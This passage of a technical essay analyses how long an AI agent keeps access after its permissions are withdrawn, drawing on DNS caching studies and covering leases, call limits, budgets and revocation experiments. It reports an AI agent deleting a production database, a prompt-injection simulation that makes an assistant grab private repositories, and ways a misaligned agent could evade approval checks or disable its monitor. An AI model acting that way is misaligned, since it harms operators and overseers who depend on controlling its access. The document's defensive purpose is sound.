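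At the 60-minute setting, about 7% of resolvers gave mixed results, with some nodes going to the old address and others to the new one. A cache closer to the user could cause this, as could several machines sharing one public address. The table leaves these resolvers out, so it may understate how often users receive stale records.

The researchers checked their classification by querying 213 of the resolvers directly and reaching another 444 through a second proxy service that could carry DNS queries. The results disagreed for only one resolver. Of the resolvers they could query from outside, 7.5% extended the TTL, compared with 14.0% of those they reached through the proxy, which were more likely to be local.

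The behaviour also clusters by provider. All 13 of the China Telecom resolvers in one list extended the TTL for every node, which looks more like company policy than unrelated faults. In China as a whole, 62% of the exit nodes used a resolver that extended the TTL, compared with 15% in Russia. The worldwide average of 8.74% is therefore a poor guide to a site's customers in one country. The sample consists of people who installed a particular free VPN, and some national figures come from few nodes (106 in Togo, where the share was highest).

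Later figures mostly come from studies of other questions. In *Public DNS Resolvers Meet Content Delivery Networks*, Kernan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the speed of public resolvers, such as Google's, with that of internet providers' resolvers. Their methods section dates the measurements to January and February 2022. They also recorded replies whose TTL was higher than the CDN had set. For names with a 20-second TTL, this happened in 5.3% of replies from the providers' resolvers but only about 0.2% of those from public ones. It never happened for names with a TTL of 3,600 seconds. Kernan and colleagues had no firm explanation. A CDN might sometimes hand out a longer TTL itself, but that would not explain the gap between the two groups of resolvers, and the pattern agrees with Bhowmick's.

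Counts this old may no longer hold, because software updates can change caching behaviour. *Dart* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which a recent version of BIND, a widely used resolver program, stored nearly 20% fewer of the supplementary records in DNS replies than an earlier version did. It is also unclear which cache a typical answer comes from. *Who Resolves Your DNS?* (2026) does not establish how often, in normal operation, answers come from caches in front of the last resolver in the chain.

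### The larger of the TTL and a minimum

In Bhowmick's experiment, the resolvers that extended a long TTL also extended the shorter ones. (The paper states the reverse, but 745 resolvers cannot be a subset of 14.) A configured minimum TTL would produce this pattern, whereas occasional timing errors would not keep affecting the same resolvers.

If a resolver's operator sets a minimum TTL of *m*, a record with a TTL of *T* stays in the cache for max(*T*, *m*), so the resolver extends the TTL only if *m* is greater than *T*. A resolver with a minimum above 30 minutes belongs to both groups, because its minimum is also above five minutes.

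Several common resolver programs, including Unbound, PowerDNS and Knot Resolver, let operators set a minimum TTL. Bhowmick looked for such minimums by querying offending resolvers through the second proxy service and reading the TTL in their first reply. The most common minimum was ten minutes, followed by one hour and then five minutes. These values are consistent with the table. A ten-minute minimum extends a five-minute TTL but not a 15-minute one, and the share falls from 6.35% to 2.87% between those two TTLs. A one-hour minimum extends a 30-minute TTL but not a 60-minute one, and the share falls from 2.53% to 0.31% there.

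Some resolvers reported the correct TTL but still served the record after it expired, which a minimum TTL does not explain. Bhowmick suspects that they failed to remove old records or did not count down the TTL properly.

When the shop lowers its TTL to five minutes before a move, a resolver with a one-hour minimum still caches the address for an hour. If the resolver fetches the old address at 11:59 and the shop changes it at noon, the resolver's users get the old address until 12:59 instead of 12:04. The earlier limit on the wait after a change, max(*T* − *L*, *s*), becomes max(*T* − *L*, *s*, *m*). Once *s* is below the minimum *m*, lowering it further makes no difference at this resolver.

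Many current TTLs are short enough for a resolver's minimum TTL to override them. According to *From req/res to pub/sub* (2025), the TTLs of address records cluster at 20, 60, 300, 600, 1,200 and 3,600 seconds. A ten-minute minimum overrides the first three values, and a one-hour minimum overrides all but the last.

A minimum cache time is more harmful in a tool gateway, because a token's expiry is a fixed time. Suppose the issuer gives the invoicing agent five-minute tokens, and the gateway keeps every "allowed" answer for ten minutes. If the gateway looks up a token just before it expires, it will accept that token until almost 15 minutes after the issuer created it, which is the sum of the two periods. The same problem occurs in chains of DNS caches, where a router with a one-hour minimum can receive a record with two seconds left and keep it for another hour.

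### Why resolvers raise TTLs and site owners lower them

A resolver's operator saves traffic and gives users faster answers by keeping records longer. Moura, Heidemann and colleagues (2019) found in *Cache Me If You Can* that longer TTLs cut the response time for one national domain from 183 milliseconds to 28.7.

Frank Denis argued in APNIC's *Stop using ridiculously low DNS TTLs* (2019) that resolvers and home routers should impose a minimum TTL. He recorded about 1.6 million lookups over a couple of hours. Half had a TTL of one minute or less, and three quarters had five minutes or less. When he replayed the lookups through a simulated cache, 47% repeated an earlier query whose stored answer had expired. That share fell to 34% when caches on the user's side applied a five-minute minimum, and to 13% with a one-hour minimum.

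Denis recommended a minimum TTL of 40 minutes to an hour and promised that "nothing bad will happen". He reasoned that nobody who moves a service to new servers expects every user to follow within 15 minutes. He also thought that many owners choose low TTLs out of habit, because of a default setting, or because they want changes to take effect without planning.

Some of his readers disagreed. One pointed out that caches look up short-lived names more often, so counting lookups exaggerates how common short TTLs are. This weakens his figures for the distribution of TTLs more than his estimate of the traffic saved. Others raised the need for failover, moving users to a backup when a server breaks. An owner can lower the TTL before a planned switch, as one reader noted, but servers also break without warning. CDNs need failover too. Bhowmick and colleagues found that 38% of the CDN-hosted sites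 they examined had TTLs under 60 seconds, which a CDN may rely on to route users around a failed location.

An unplanned failover is the DNS event most like the theft of a token, because in both cases the short lifetime has to be set beforehand. Denis's minimum would misdirect a website's visitors for up to an hour after a failover, and the same setting on a gateway would let a thief keep making payments for up to an extra hour.

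Resilience is a separate argument for keeping old records. In the mailing-list discussion that prompted Moura's study, one contributor wanted domain owners to have "sole control of how long my data is cached". Colm MacCárthaigh replied that he would rather have every resolver serve old records for at least a few hours when the authoritative servers are unreachable. He accepted that records might then persist for a domain somebody was trying to take down. The IETF later adopted a version of this exception that applies only after an attempt to refresh the record fails. A configured minimum TTL applies even when the authoritative server is working and has a newer answer.

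### Records that outlast their signatures

Bhowmick and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to the case of a signed token. A resolver that checks DNSSEC signatures must drop a record when its signature expires, even if its TTL has not run out.

The researchers gave their records a TTL of 60 minutes and signatures that expired after 30. They sent each exit node to the test site, waited until the signature had expired but the TTL had not, and sent it there again. To find the resolvers that checked signatures, they also published a name with a deliberately wrong signature and looked for nodes that could reach the correctly signed name but not this one.

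Few resolvers passed that preliminary test. Of 4,917 that requested signatures, only 646 (13.1%) rejected the bad one. Among these 646:

- 235 (36.4%) fetched a new record after the signature had expired, as they should.
- 285 (44.1%) served the old record from their cache.
- The other 126 gave mixed results.

The most likely explanation is that the 285 resolvers checked the signature when the record arrived, stored the record as valid, and then checked only the TTL. A gateway that keeps a cached decision past the token's expiry has the same fault. In both cases, the signature and expiry are intact, but the machine doesn't check them again.

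The experiment used only one combination of times, so it does not show how long these resolvers would have kept serving the record. It also created an unusual situation, because a well-run domain replaces its signatures long before they expire. A resolver's operator could therefore miss this fault for years. Tokens expire all day, so a gateway's operator has more chances to catch the error, but only if somebody tests for it. To test a gateway with the same method, the operator can make a harmless call with a token that is about to expire, wait until the token has expired but the cached decision has not, and repeat the call with the same token. The gateway should refuse the second call.

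### Deleted domains that still resolve

When a domain serves a phishing site, the organisation that runs its top-level domain can delete the name. The organisation's servers then stop referring resolvers to the phishing domain's own servers. Deletion is the closest thing DNS has to revocation. Resolvers may keep using a stored referral until its TTL runs out, and after that they should get a response that the name does not exist.

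Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2012) showed that a deleted domain name could keep resolving worldwide, and called such names ghost domains. Broadly, a resolver could accept fresh copies of the referral from the deleted domain's own servers and restart the countdown each time, without going back to the servers that had deleted the name. The resolver obeyed each copy's TTL, but the party that had lost the name could keep renewing the referral.

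Software makers dealt with the original attack, but Li, Liu and colleagues found two new variants (*Ghost Domain Reloaded*, 2023). All 41 public resolver services they examined were vulnerable, including Google's and Cloudflare's. They then tested 210,000 resolvers and found that more than 25% could still resolve a name a month after it had been revoked and the cached copies should have expired.

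This 25% measures what an attacker can achieve by working to keep a name resolvable, so it is not comparable with Bhowmick's 8.74%, which measures what resolvers do without interference. The attack violates no DNS specification, so even a resolver that handles TTLs perfectly can be vulnerable. Seven software makers and 15 resolver operators had confirmed the flaws by publication, and some were issuing fixes. *The ghost domain problem in DNS, and what we're doing about it*, a post by the website-monitoring company Oh Dear, points to an IETF draft on having resolvers revalidate stored referrals.

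The invoicing agent's tokens avoid this problem because only the issuer can renew them. The holiday-planning agents would lose that protection if the coordinating agent could extend the flight agent's token on its own. If the user revoked the original grant, the coordinating agent could keep giving the flight agent new, correctly dated tokens without checking whether the grant was still valid.

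## Models of what an agent can do before its access ends

### Leases

A lease gives its holder stated rights for a limited time. Gray and Cheriton's *Leases* (1989) describes a workstation that keeps a local copy of a program from a file server under a ten-second lease. During the ten seconds, the workstation can run its copy without contacting the server. After that, it has to check with the server and extend the lease. If somebody installs a new version during a lease, the server holds it back until every workstation with a lease has agreed or its lease has expired. A crashed workstation can therefore delay the new version by ten seconds at most.

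Gray and Cheriton point out that a DNS TTL, unlike a lease, does not stop the owner from changing a record while old copies are still in use. Access tokens are similar, since an issuer can withdraw a permission while a gateway is still acting on it. But tokens share the most useful property of leases, which is that the right lapses unless the authority extends it. In Gray and Cheriton's design for files that many machines share, the server regularly sends every machine an extension. When a file is about to change, the server leaves it out of the next extension and waits for the current leases to expire, so no machine has to receive or confirm a withdrawal. An issuer can end an agent's access in the same way by refusing to renew its token.

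The length of a lease is a compromise between two extremes. With a lease of zero, the holder checks with the server every time it uses the data, while an endless lease requires the server to notify the holder of every change. The prototype of the Andrew file system checked whenever a user opened a file, which overloaded the server as the system grew. The later version relied on notices from the server, but each machine also polled the server every ten minutes in case a notice failed to arrive. Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease would remove 90% of the checking traffic, and that longer leases would save little more.

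The lease guarantee depends on clocks that keep reasonable time and on workstations that stop using a copy when the lease ends. A workstation with a slow clock may use its copy for too long. That fault is rare among cooperating machines, but an agent under someone else's control could deliberately ignore its time limit, so the gateway or the service has to enforce it.

*CreepScope* (2026), a study of permissions that agents keep after using them, applies leases to agents and counts one "capability-step" for each permission an agent holds during one step of a task. Across 12 scripted workflows, three schemes that never withdrew permissions left an average of 13 capability-steps after the last use. A lease that ended with each step left none, though the study acknowledges that this follows from the scheme's definition. More informatively, giving the agent full access added another 91 capability-steps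 for permissions the task never needed, which a narrower initial grant would prevent.

### The longest wait after the operator withdraws permission

Let *L* be the lifetime of the invoicing agent's tokens (15 minutes) and *C* be how long the gateway stores an "allowed" decision (10 minutes). The operator withdraws permission by telling the issuer to stop granting the agent tokens. In the worst case, the issuer granted one just before that. If the gateway drops its stored decision when the token expires, the agent keeps its access for at most *L*, which is enough time for 9,000 calls at 10 calls a second.

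If the gateway stores each decision for ten minutes after the lookup and ignores the token's expiry, the limit becomes *L* + *C*. Suppose the gateway restarts in the token's last second and loses its stored decisions. It looks up the token again while it is still active and stores "allowed" for another ten minutes. The agent then has 25 minutes in total, or 15,000 calls. The overrun is usually smaller. For example, a gateway that looks up the token at minute 0 and again at minute 10 keeps the second answer until minute 20.

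If every cache in a chain starts its own timer, the limit is *L* + *C*₁ + *C*₂ + …, where *L* is the credential's lifetime and each *C* is how long a cache keeps its entry. For a 15-minute credential, a second ten-minute cache behind the gateway raises the limit to 35 minutes.

Some caches restart the countdown each time they use an entry, so that popular entries stay in memory. If a cache does this with permissions, a permission in regular use never expires. The invoicing agent calls ten times a second, so its entry would never go unused for ten minutes. An attacker could keep the entry from expiring with one call every nine minutes, much as the owner of a ghost domain keeps a deleted name working.

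The operator can shorten the lag by also revoking the current token. The longest lag is then *C*, or the token's remaining lifetime if that is shorter and the gateway respects expiry.

| Operator's action | How the gateway stores "allowed" | Longest wait | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the next token | Until the token expires, at most | *L* = 15 minutes | 9,000 |
| Refuses the next token | For 10 minutes from each lookup | *L* + *C* = 25 minutes | 15,000 |
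| Refuses the next token | As above, with a second 10-minute cache behind it | *L* + 2*C* = 35 minutes | 21,000 |
| Refuses the next token | For 10 minutes from each use | No limit | No limit |
| Revokes the current token too | For 10 minutes from each lookup | *C* = 10 minutes | 6,000 |

When a gateway ignores expiry, *C* has much the same effect as a resolver's minimum TTL. Cutting the token lifetime from 15 minutes to one would reduce the worst case only from 25 minutes to 11. For a busy agent, reducing *C* is often the better trade-off. If the gateway caches decisions for ten seconds instead of ten minutes, it makes one lookup for every 100 calls rather than every 6,000. That still avoids 99% of the lookups and limits the agent to at most 100 calls after a revocation.

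These figures count the calls that the gateway accepts, but a service may carry out an accepted call much later. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an operator who cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the agent's process exit. But a queue has already accepted a message from the task, and a worker on another machine can still act on it. If the invoicing agent schedules 500 payments for Friday and loses its access on Wednesday, the payments may still go out. Zhu and Wang want each service to check permissions again when it commits an action, and to refuse work that depends on a withdrawn permission.

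### How long misuse goes unnoticed

An operator withdraws a permission only after learning that something is wrong. Let *D* be the time from the start of the misuse until the operator tells the issuer to stop.

A thief who has only the access token can't renew it, so the token's lifetime, *L*, limits the theft even if nobody notices. Cutting *L* from 60 minutes to five makes the longest exposure window twelve times shorter. At the agent's usual rate, the thief could make 3,000 calls instead of 36,000. If a gateway adds ten minutes to each window, they become 15 and 70 minutes, and the reduction is less than fivefold.

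A hijacked agent whose runtime keeps renewing its token has access for up to *D* + *L*. The operator notices after *D*, the issuer refuses the next token, and the last one runs out. The benefit of a shorter lifetime now depends on how quickly somebody notices:

| Time to detection | With 60-minute tokens | With 5-minute tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 hour 1 minute | 6 minutes | 90% |
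| 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour 5 minutes | 46% |
| 6 hours | 7 hours | 6 hours 5 minutes | 13% |
| 30 days | 30 days 1 hour | 30 days 5 minutes | 0.1% |

Short tokens therefore help most when the operator already detects hijackings quickly. An operator who takes six hours to notice a hijacking would gain more by halving that time than by any change to the token lifetime.

The length of the window also differs from the chance of harm within it. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) suggests a simple formula for the risk over a window of length *T*, 1 − e^(−λ*T*), where λ is the average rate of the harmful event. If a thief makes one damaging payment an hour on average, the chance of at least one is 63% in 60 minutes and 8% in five, so making the window twelve times shorter cuts the risk by a factor of about eight. For a hijacked agent with the same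 rate and a six-hour *D*, the chance is above 99.7% whether credentials last 60 minutes or five.

Some leaks go unnoticed for much longer than six hours. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found that working API credentials exposed on public websites stayed there for 12 months on average, and only about 10% disappeared in the first month. These figures measure how long the credentials were exposed, and some may never have been stolen. Expiry still helps most in this situation, because a one-hour token on a public page would be worthless for almost all of those 12 months.

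Many agents don't have such tokens. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. A static key may last for months or never expire, in which case *L* gives little protection even against a thief who cannot renew.

### Renewal as a decision

The issuer in the running example checks only the client secret, so a misaligned agent can also keep its access for up to *D* + *L*. Its *D* may be especially long. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, warns that harm can build up through gradual drift without any single act clearly signaling danger. The invoicing agent's split payments are an example, since each is below the approval limit. The same study reports an experiment in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before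 they happened. At ten calls a second, four steps take less than half a second, so only an automatic response could use the warning.

The calculation changes if the issuer examines the agent's conduct before each renewal. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger a revocation, including the end of the task, a change of model or prompt, abnormal call patterns and detected injections. An issuer could check for the same events at renewal. Suppose an agent starts to misbehave just after a renewal, and each later check catches it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The agent keeps its access for *L*/*p* on average. With *p* at 10%, that is ten hours for 60-minute tokens and 50 minutes for five-minute tokens, again a factor of 12.

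Real checks are unlikely to be independent. A rule that compares each payment with the approval limit will pass a payment split into amounts below that limit, however often the rule runs. A person might spot the pattern, but five-minute tokens would require 288 decisions a day for each agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but a person who approves nearly everything is a weak check on the few that are not.

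Parkinson and colleagues propose a limit that needs neither detection nor constant review. An agent has a small set of permanent permissions and leases any others. Each lease uses units from a budget for as long as the agent holds it, at least one a minute for read access and at least three a minute for write access. In their worked example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at five a minute, so the agent can use at most 900 units in any hour unless its owner approves more.

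Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated attack on a coding assistant. Hidden instructions make the assistant request access to one private repository after another. It gains access to eight before the budget runs out, then loses access to all of them more than 40 minutes before the leases would have expired. A separate rule, not the budget, prevents the leak by forbidding a session that has read both untrusted text and private data from posting anything publicly. The researchers chose the numbers to make the mechanism visible and leave its effect on real agents as an open question.

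Automatic expiry can still help without any judgement about conduct, if each renewal requires a signal from a supervisor. Zhu and Wang note that short-lived or heartbeat-renewed credentials limit how long an agent keeps its authority after its controller is lost. Suppose a company shuts down the server that supervises the invoicing agent and forgets about the agent. Without the server's signal, the agent can't renew its credentials and loses access within *L*. The same arrangement protects against an agent that disables its monitor, since it would cut off its own renewals. However, a fault in the monitor also stops healthy agents.

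An agent's silence is much less informative. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) has a server mark an agent as unreachable if no message arrives for 2.5 of its reporting intervals. This detects agents that have crashed or lost their connection, and an operator could then let their tokens lapse. The protocol deals separately with agents that keep reporting while hung or compromised. A misaligned agent that otherwise works normally will report on time, so the timeout won't detect it.

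### Parakhin's four rules

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that minutes and seconds are the wrong units for limiting a fast agent. If withdrawing access takes a minute to have effect, a person making one request a second can make 60 unauthorized requests, while an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000.

Parakhin's model borrows from processor design. In a computer with several processors, each keeps copies of shared data, and the hardware needs a rule for discarding a copy once another processor has changed the original. Parakhin treats a permission as the shared data and the agent's credential as the copy. He works out, under four rules, how many calls an agent can make after the authority starts to withdraw the permission. In the table, *v* is the number of calls the agent makes per tick, the simulation's unit of time.

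| Rule | How the permission ends | Most calls after withdrawal | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | The authority immediately notifies every agent that holds it | *v* × network delay | 500 |
| Lazy | The agent checks with the authority at intervals | *v* × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| Lease | It expires | *v* × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Operation count | It covers *n* calls, after which the agent must ask for another | *n* | 50 |

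The results come from a simulated sales agent that makes exactly 100 calls per tick. The authority withdraws the agent's permission at the start of the run. A notice takes five ticks to arrive, the checks are 23 ticks apart, the lease lasts 60 ticks and the operation limit is 50. Ten runs gave identical figures.

Parakhin reports that all four results match his predictions exactly, but this mainly confirms that the program implements the formulas, because nothing in this scenario is random and the inputs fix each result. The eager figure is 100 × 5, the lease figure is 100 × 60, and the operation-count figure is the limit he chose. The lazy figure matches only because his calculation uses a network delay of one tick, although the scenario's settings list five. With five, the formula gives 2,800. His headline result, a 120-fold advantage for operation counts over leases, is 6,000 divided by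 50. A lease of half a tick would also have allowed 50 calls.

In a banking scenario with slower agents, operation counts no longer allow the fewest unauthorized calls. A payment agent delegates to others in a chain of three, and each agent acts at random in about half of the ticks. The average number of unauthorized calls was 14.9 with notices, 29.9 with leases, 32.3 with operation counts and 35.3 with periodic checks. Simple arithmetic also predicts most of these results. Three agents that act half the time make about 15 calls in the ten ticks a notice takes to arrive, and about 30 in the 20 ticks left on the lease when the authority withdrew access. The lease would have allowed far more unauthorized calls if the authority had withdrawn access just after the 120-tick lease began.

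Parakhin also simulates agents that suddenly speed up and trigger an automatic revocation. Operation counts allowed 16 unauthorized calls on average, while leases allowed about 2,951, a 184-fold difference. But the leases lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation stopped after 300, so no lease could expire. Periodic checks did better than operation counts, with 10.8 calls.

The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how agents behave in practice, but the argument from the formulas still stands. Three of the limits grow with the agent's speed and the fourth does not, so an operator can use the fourth to state the largest number of calls a hijacked agent could make after a withdrawal, without predicting how fast it will act.

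### Limits on the number of calls

Parakhin notes that the OpenID Foundation's white paper on agent identity also proposes counting operations. In the paper, South writes that time-based expiry works poorly for fast agents, and that revocation is "largely unsolved" when agents pass tokens down a chain without contacting the issuer. If each credential covers a fixed number of operations, an agent can do only a predictable amount of damage when revocation comes late.

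For an agent that makes calls at a steady rate *v*, a limit of *n* calls is the same as a lifetime of *n*/*v*. The invoicing agent makes 50 calls in five seconds, so with a limit of 50 it would have to renew 17,280 times a day, compared with 96 times for 15-minute tokens. Parakhin estimates the overhead at 2% when *n* is 50 and 10% when *n* is 10, assuming each renewal takes one tick.

Time limits and call limits differ in how much they allow when an agent's call rate changes. Suppose an agent normally makes a few calls an hour, and an attacker makes it send 100 a second. A 15-minute token would allow 90,000 calls, while a 50-call token would still allow only 50. A time limit works better for a slow agent. If an agent makes one call a day, a thief could find its 50-call token in an old log and use it weeks after it was issued. A sensible token has both limits and expires when it reaches either.

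*SAGA* (2025), a working system for controlling how agents contact each other, issues such tokens. Before contacting another agent, an agent obtains a one-time key from a central provider and exchanges it for a token with an expiry and a maximum number of requests. The receiving agent checks both limits at every request. In tests with a limit of ten requests, the system added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between half a minute and six minutes. It blocked seven of the eight attacks its designers tried. In the eighth, an agent with a valid token could misuse the token until it expired or reached its request limit.

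The receiver should do the counting. In Parakhin's algorithm, the agent tracks its remaining operations and asks for renewal when none are left. That is adequate for a simulation, but a hijacked agent could ignore the counter, and a thief could make several copies of the token, each with its own count. In the running example, the gateway would have to count. If the company ran several gateways, they would need a shared record, or each would allow the full number of operations.

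Retries complicate the count. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) considers an agent that is allowed to buy one item and whose request times out. The purchase may have gone through, so retrying could buy a second item. The paper recommends recording the request and its unknown outcome so that later decisions can account for it. A gateway could count the call when it sends it and restore the allowance only if the service confirms that nothing happened. Otherwise, an attacker who can cause timeouts might get extra calls.

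Limiting the number of calls per token does little when detection is slow. Until somebody notices the misuse, the issuer grants a new token each time the old one runs out, so the agent can make up to *vD* + *n* calls. If *D* is six hours, the invoicing agent could make 216,050 calls on 50-call tokens and 225,000 on 15-minute tokens, a difference of 4%.

A cap on renewals would help because it applies even if nobody is watching. In *SAGA*, an agent's owner decides how many one-time keys to allow each of the other agents. With 15 keys and ten requests per token, another agent can make 150 requests until the owner provides more keys. This limit suits an assistant that arranges a few meetings. The invoicing agent makes 864,000 calls on an ordinary day, so any cap high enough for it to do its job would also allow a lot of abuse.

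### A single call that deletes a database

An operation count treats all calls alike, so a limit of 50 permits 50 deletions as readily as 50 lookups. Parakhin cites the Replit coding agent that deleted a production database as an example of the danger, but a deletion can take a single call. He concedes that his limit applies to the number of operations, not their impact, and that an attacker could choose the most damaging ones. Short lifetimes have the same weakness. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports a deletion that took nine seconds, and a five-minute token lasts more than 30 times as long.

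A limit on the number of operations is not enough on its own, because a single call can be disastrous. The system has to check such calls before they run. The limit still reduces harm that builds up over many calls, as with payments or copied customer records, where the fiftieth call does about as much damage as the first.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a way to limit the lasting damage an agent can do. Before each action, a trusted program outside the agent estimates the loss likely to remain after refunds, backups and other remedies, and reserves that amount from a shared budget. Cancelling a draft order would use almost none of the budget, but deleting a database that has no backup could require more than the entire budget, so the program would refuse it. If the program can't identify an action, it reserves the highest amount that might apply.

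Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 purchasing agents that all react to the same price alert. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and their company can tolerate a total exposure of $250,000. When a gateway checked only the individual orders, the agents exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a shared budget, they never exceeded the limit, but the gateway admitted only 14% of the orders that followed the alert.

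The simulation also included a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once the observed losses reach the limit. Losses reached 1.03 times the limit when the breaker received loss data immediately, and 2.2 times the limit when the data was 50 ticks old. This delay is another instance of *D*, and reserving the money beforehand avoids it.

A budget can stop a call from exceeding it only if the amount the call will use is known beforehand. *Agent Contracts* (2026) limits how much text an agent's language model may process, which is known only after a call finishes, so its budgets can stop later calls but not one call that exceeds the budget by itself. Amounts set beforehand can also be wrong. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that losses could still exceed the budget if somebody had misclassified the actions, or if many of them went wrong for the same reason.

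Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, places a separate limit on the number of irreversible actions, which an operator could set to zero. His system also compares each call with the task that the user declared at the start. He tested it by inserting the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the result did not depend on whether a model would fall for a trick. The comparison with the declared task cut successful destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, but the agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks.

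An even narrower token authorizes a single action. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a token that contains a fingerprint of the exact action, a ceiling on its cost and an expiry. The model can only propose actions, and a separate program carries them out if it receives a matching token. The token stops working if circumstances have changed since the approval. For example, nobody could use a token for paying one €300 invoice to delete anything.

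With single-action tokens, control depends entirely on whoever approves the actions. The invoicing agent would need ten approvals a second, so a program would have to give nearly all of them. That program might approve every part of a split payment because each part looks normal. Parkinson and colleagues require approval at each use only for irreversible actions, or forbid those actions altogether. A person might approve the invoicing agent's first payment to a new bank account, while the token's limits restrict its other calls.

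## Experiments that withdraw permissions from running agents

The calculations for the invoicing agent assumed a single gateway. Larger companies run several, and a revocation notice may pass through other servers before reaching them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a notice gets most of the way to the gateways and then stops.

### Six stages from revocation to effect

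Suppose the company now runs eight gateways. The issuer sends a signed notice to two receivers, and each receiver passes it on to four gateways. Liu and colleagues divide the path of a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Issuer |
| C1 | The issuer's sending program has queued a signed notice | Sending program |
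| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | Sending program |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the notice | Receiver |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored the refusal and returned a receipt | Gateways |
| C5 | No forbidden call has changed anything during a set observation period | Services behind the gateways |

They call a revocation complete only if it has passed C0, C4 and C5. Passing the stages in between shows progress but is not evidence about the gateways. The verdict covers only the gateways, calls and period that the operator listed beforehand, because no test can show that an unlisted gateway will refuse a future call.

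Liu and colleagues also prove that delivery records alone can't show whether a revocation is complete. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3, when both receivers have stored the notice. In one, all eight gateways then refuse the agent's calls. In the other, one gateway never gets the notice and lets a payment through. A program that reads only the records up to C3 has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, "complete" or "not complete", and will be wrong about one of them.

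The proof does not rule out systems that offer a further guarantee, such as gateways that refuse all calls when they lose contact with their receiver. A token's expiry can serve the same purpose. If every gateway stops accepting the agent's token at 12:15 and the issuer issues no new ones, the operator can treat the token as unusable from 12:15 without any receipts. That conclusion would be false if a lifetime override let a gateway accept the token after 12:15.

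Liu and colleagues applied their definition by writing a monitoring program that gathers the evidence and returns one of four verdicts: complete, partial, indeterminate or violated. If a forbidden call gets through, the verdict stays "violated" even if the missing receipt arrives later.

The researchers compared the monitoring program with simpler rules in eight scenarios, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that relied on the receiver's stored notice (C3) classified all eight as complete. A rule that waited for the gateways' receipts (C4) classified six as complete, including three in which forbidden calls had got through. The monitoring program classified only the completed revocation as complete. The researchers designed the scenarios around these failures, so the counts don't indicate how often real systems would make such mistakes.

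### A receiver cut off from its gateways

For their main test, Liu and colleagues built this layout on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source login server, acted as the issuer and sent standard CAEP notices. The gateways stood in front of a file service and a database. The researchers counted the files and database rows directly, so the results did not depend on the gateways' reports.

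The test took its 225 calls from records of agents working on MCPMark, a set of benchmark tasks for agents that use tools, and did not run a language model. The records did not include the contents of the calls, so the test replaced each one with a harmless call that created a file or added a row.

Each round of the test, which the researchers call a block, had three phases:

1. **Normal delivery.** Keycloak ended the agent's session, both receivers passed on the notice, and the gateways denied all 225 calls.
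2. **Fault.** A firewall rule stopped the second receiver from contacting its four gateways but left every other connection open. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice. Its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every one took effect. The first receiver's gateways denied the other 113.
3. **Recovery.** The researchers removed the rule, the notice reached the remaining gateways, and all eight denied every call.

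Half of the blocks ran the fault before normal delivery, in case the order mattered. The result was the same in all 30 blocks and in 30 more on a second set of 16 machines. The fault let through 3,360 calls in each set.

The 49.78% share of calls that got through is a result of the test's layout, not an incident rate. The researchers divided the calls evenly among eight gateways, four of which depended on the second receiver, and calculated the figure of 112 before the test began. If that receiver had served only one gateway, about an eighth of the calls would have got through. For the same reason, the 60 identical blocks show that the test is repeatable but are not 60 independent observations of how companies' systems behave. The test does show that an issuer can have a record of successful delivery while half of the gateways still accept the agent's calls.

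A further test on one machine used different software to make the access decisions and to create the fault, and 112 of 225 calls again got through. A bug in the original gateways is therefore an unlikely explanation.

A second delivery route doesn't necessarily help. Keycloak can send notices to a receiver or let the receiver collect them, and both methods worked when the rest of the path was intact. But once a receiver has acknowledged a notice, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer holds it for collection. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a notice pending until the gateways have confirmed it, or giving gateways another source they can check directly.

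The researchers compared ten ways of spreading revocations in a simulation with 1,000 gateways. When a fifth of the gateways could not receive direct notices, combining notices with an independent repair route let through an average of 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for regular checks of a signed log. With half of the gateways cut off, the repair route still limited outdated calls to 1.7 per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 they had set in advance.

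A cache that expired after 60 seconds also failed their requirements, because expiry leaves no record that a gateway acted on a particular revocation. Operators will need that record if they have to show an auditor when access ended, but may not if they only want the access to end.

### The same fault with a live agent

Liu and colleagues tested a running agent because, unlike a replayed call, an agent can respond to a refusal by retrying, choosing another tool or giving up. They ran the standard MCPMark agent, with OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini, on ten file and database tasks. The agent attempted each task twice under each of three conditions: no revocation, a revocation delivered normally, and a revocation that the receivers stored but did not pass on. The revocation came after the agent's first tool call had finished but before it received the result.

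Under normal delivery, the agent made 31 further calls in 17 of the 20 runs, and the gateways denied all of them. In the other three runs it stopped after its first call. Under the fault, it made 344 further calls in 18 runs. The gateways allowed all of these calls, which led to 145 changes to files or the database.

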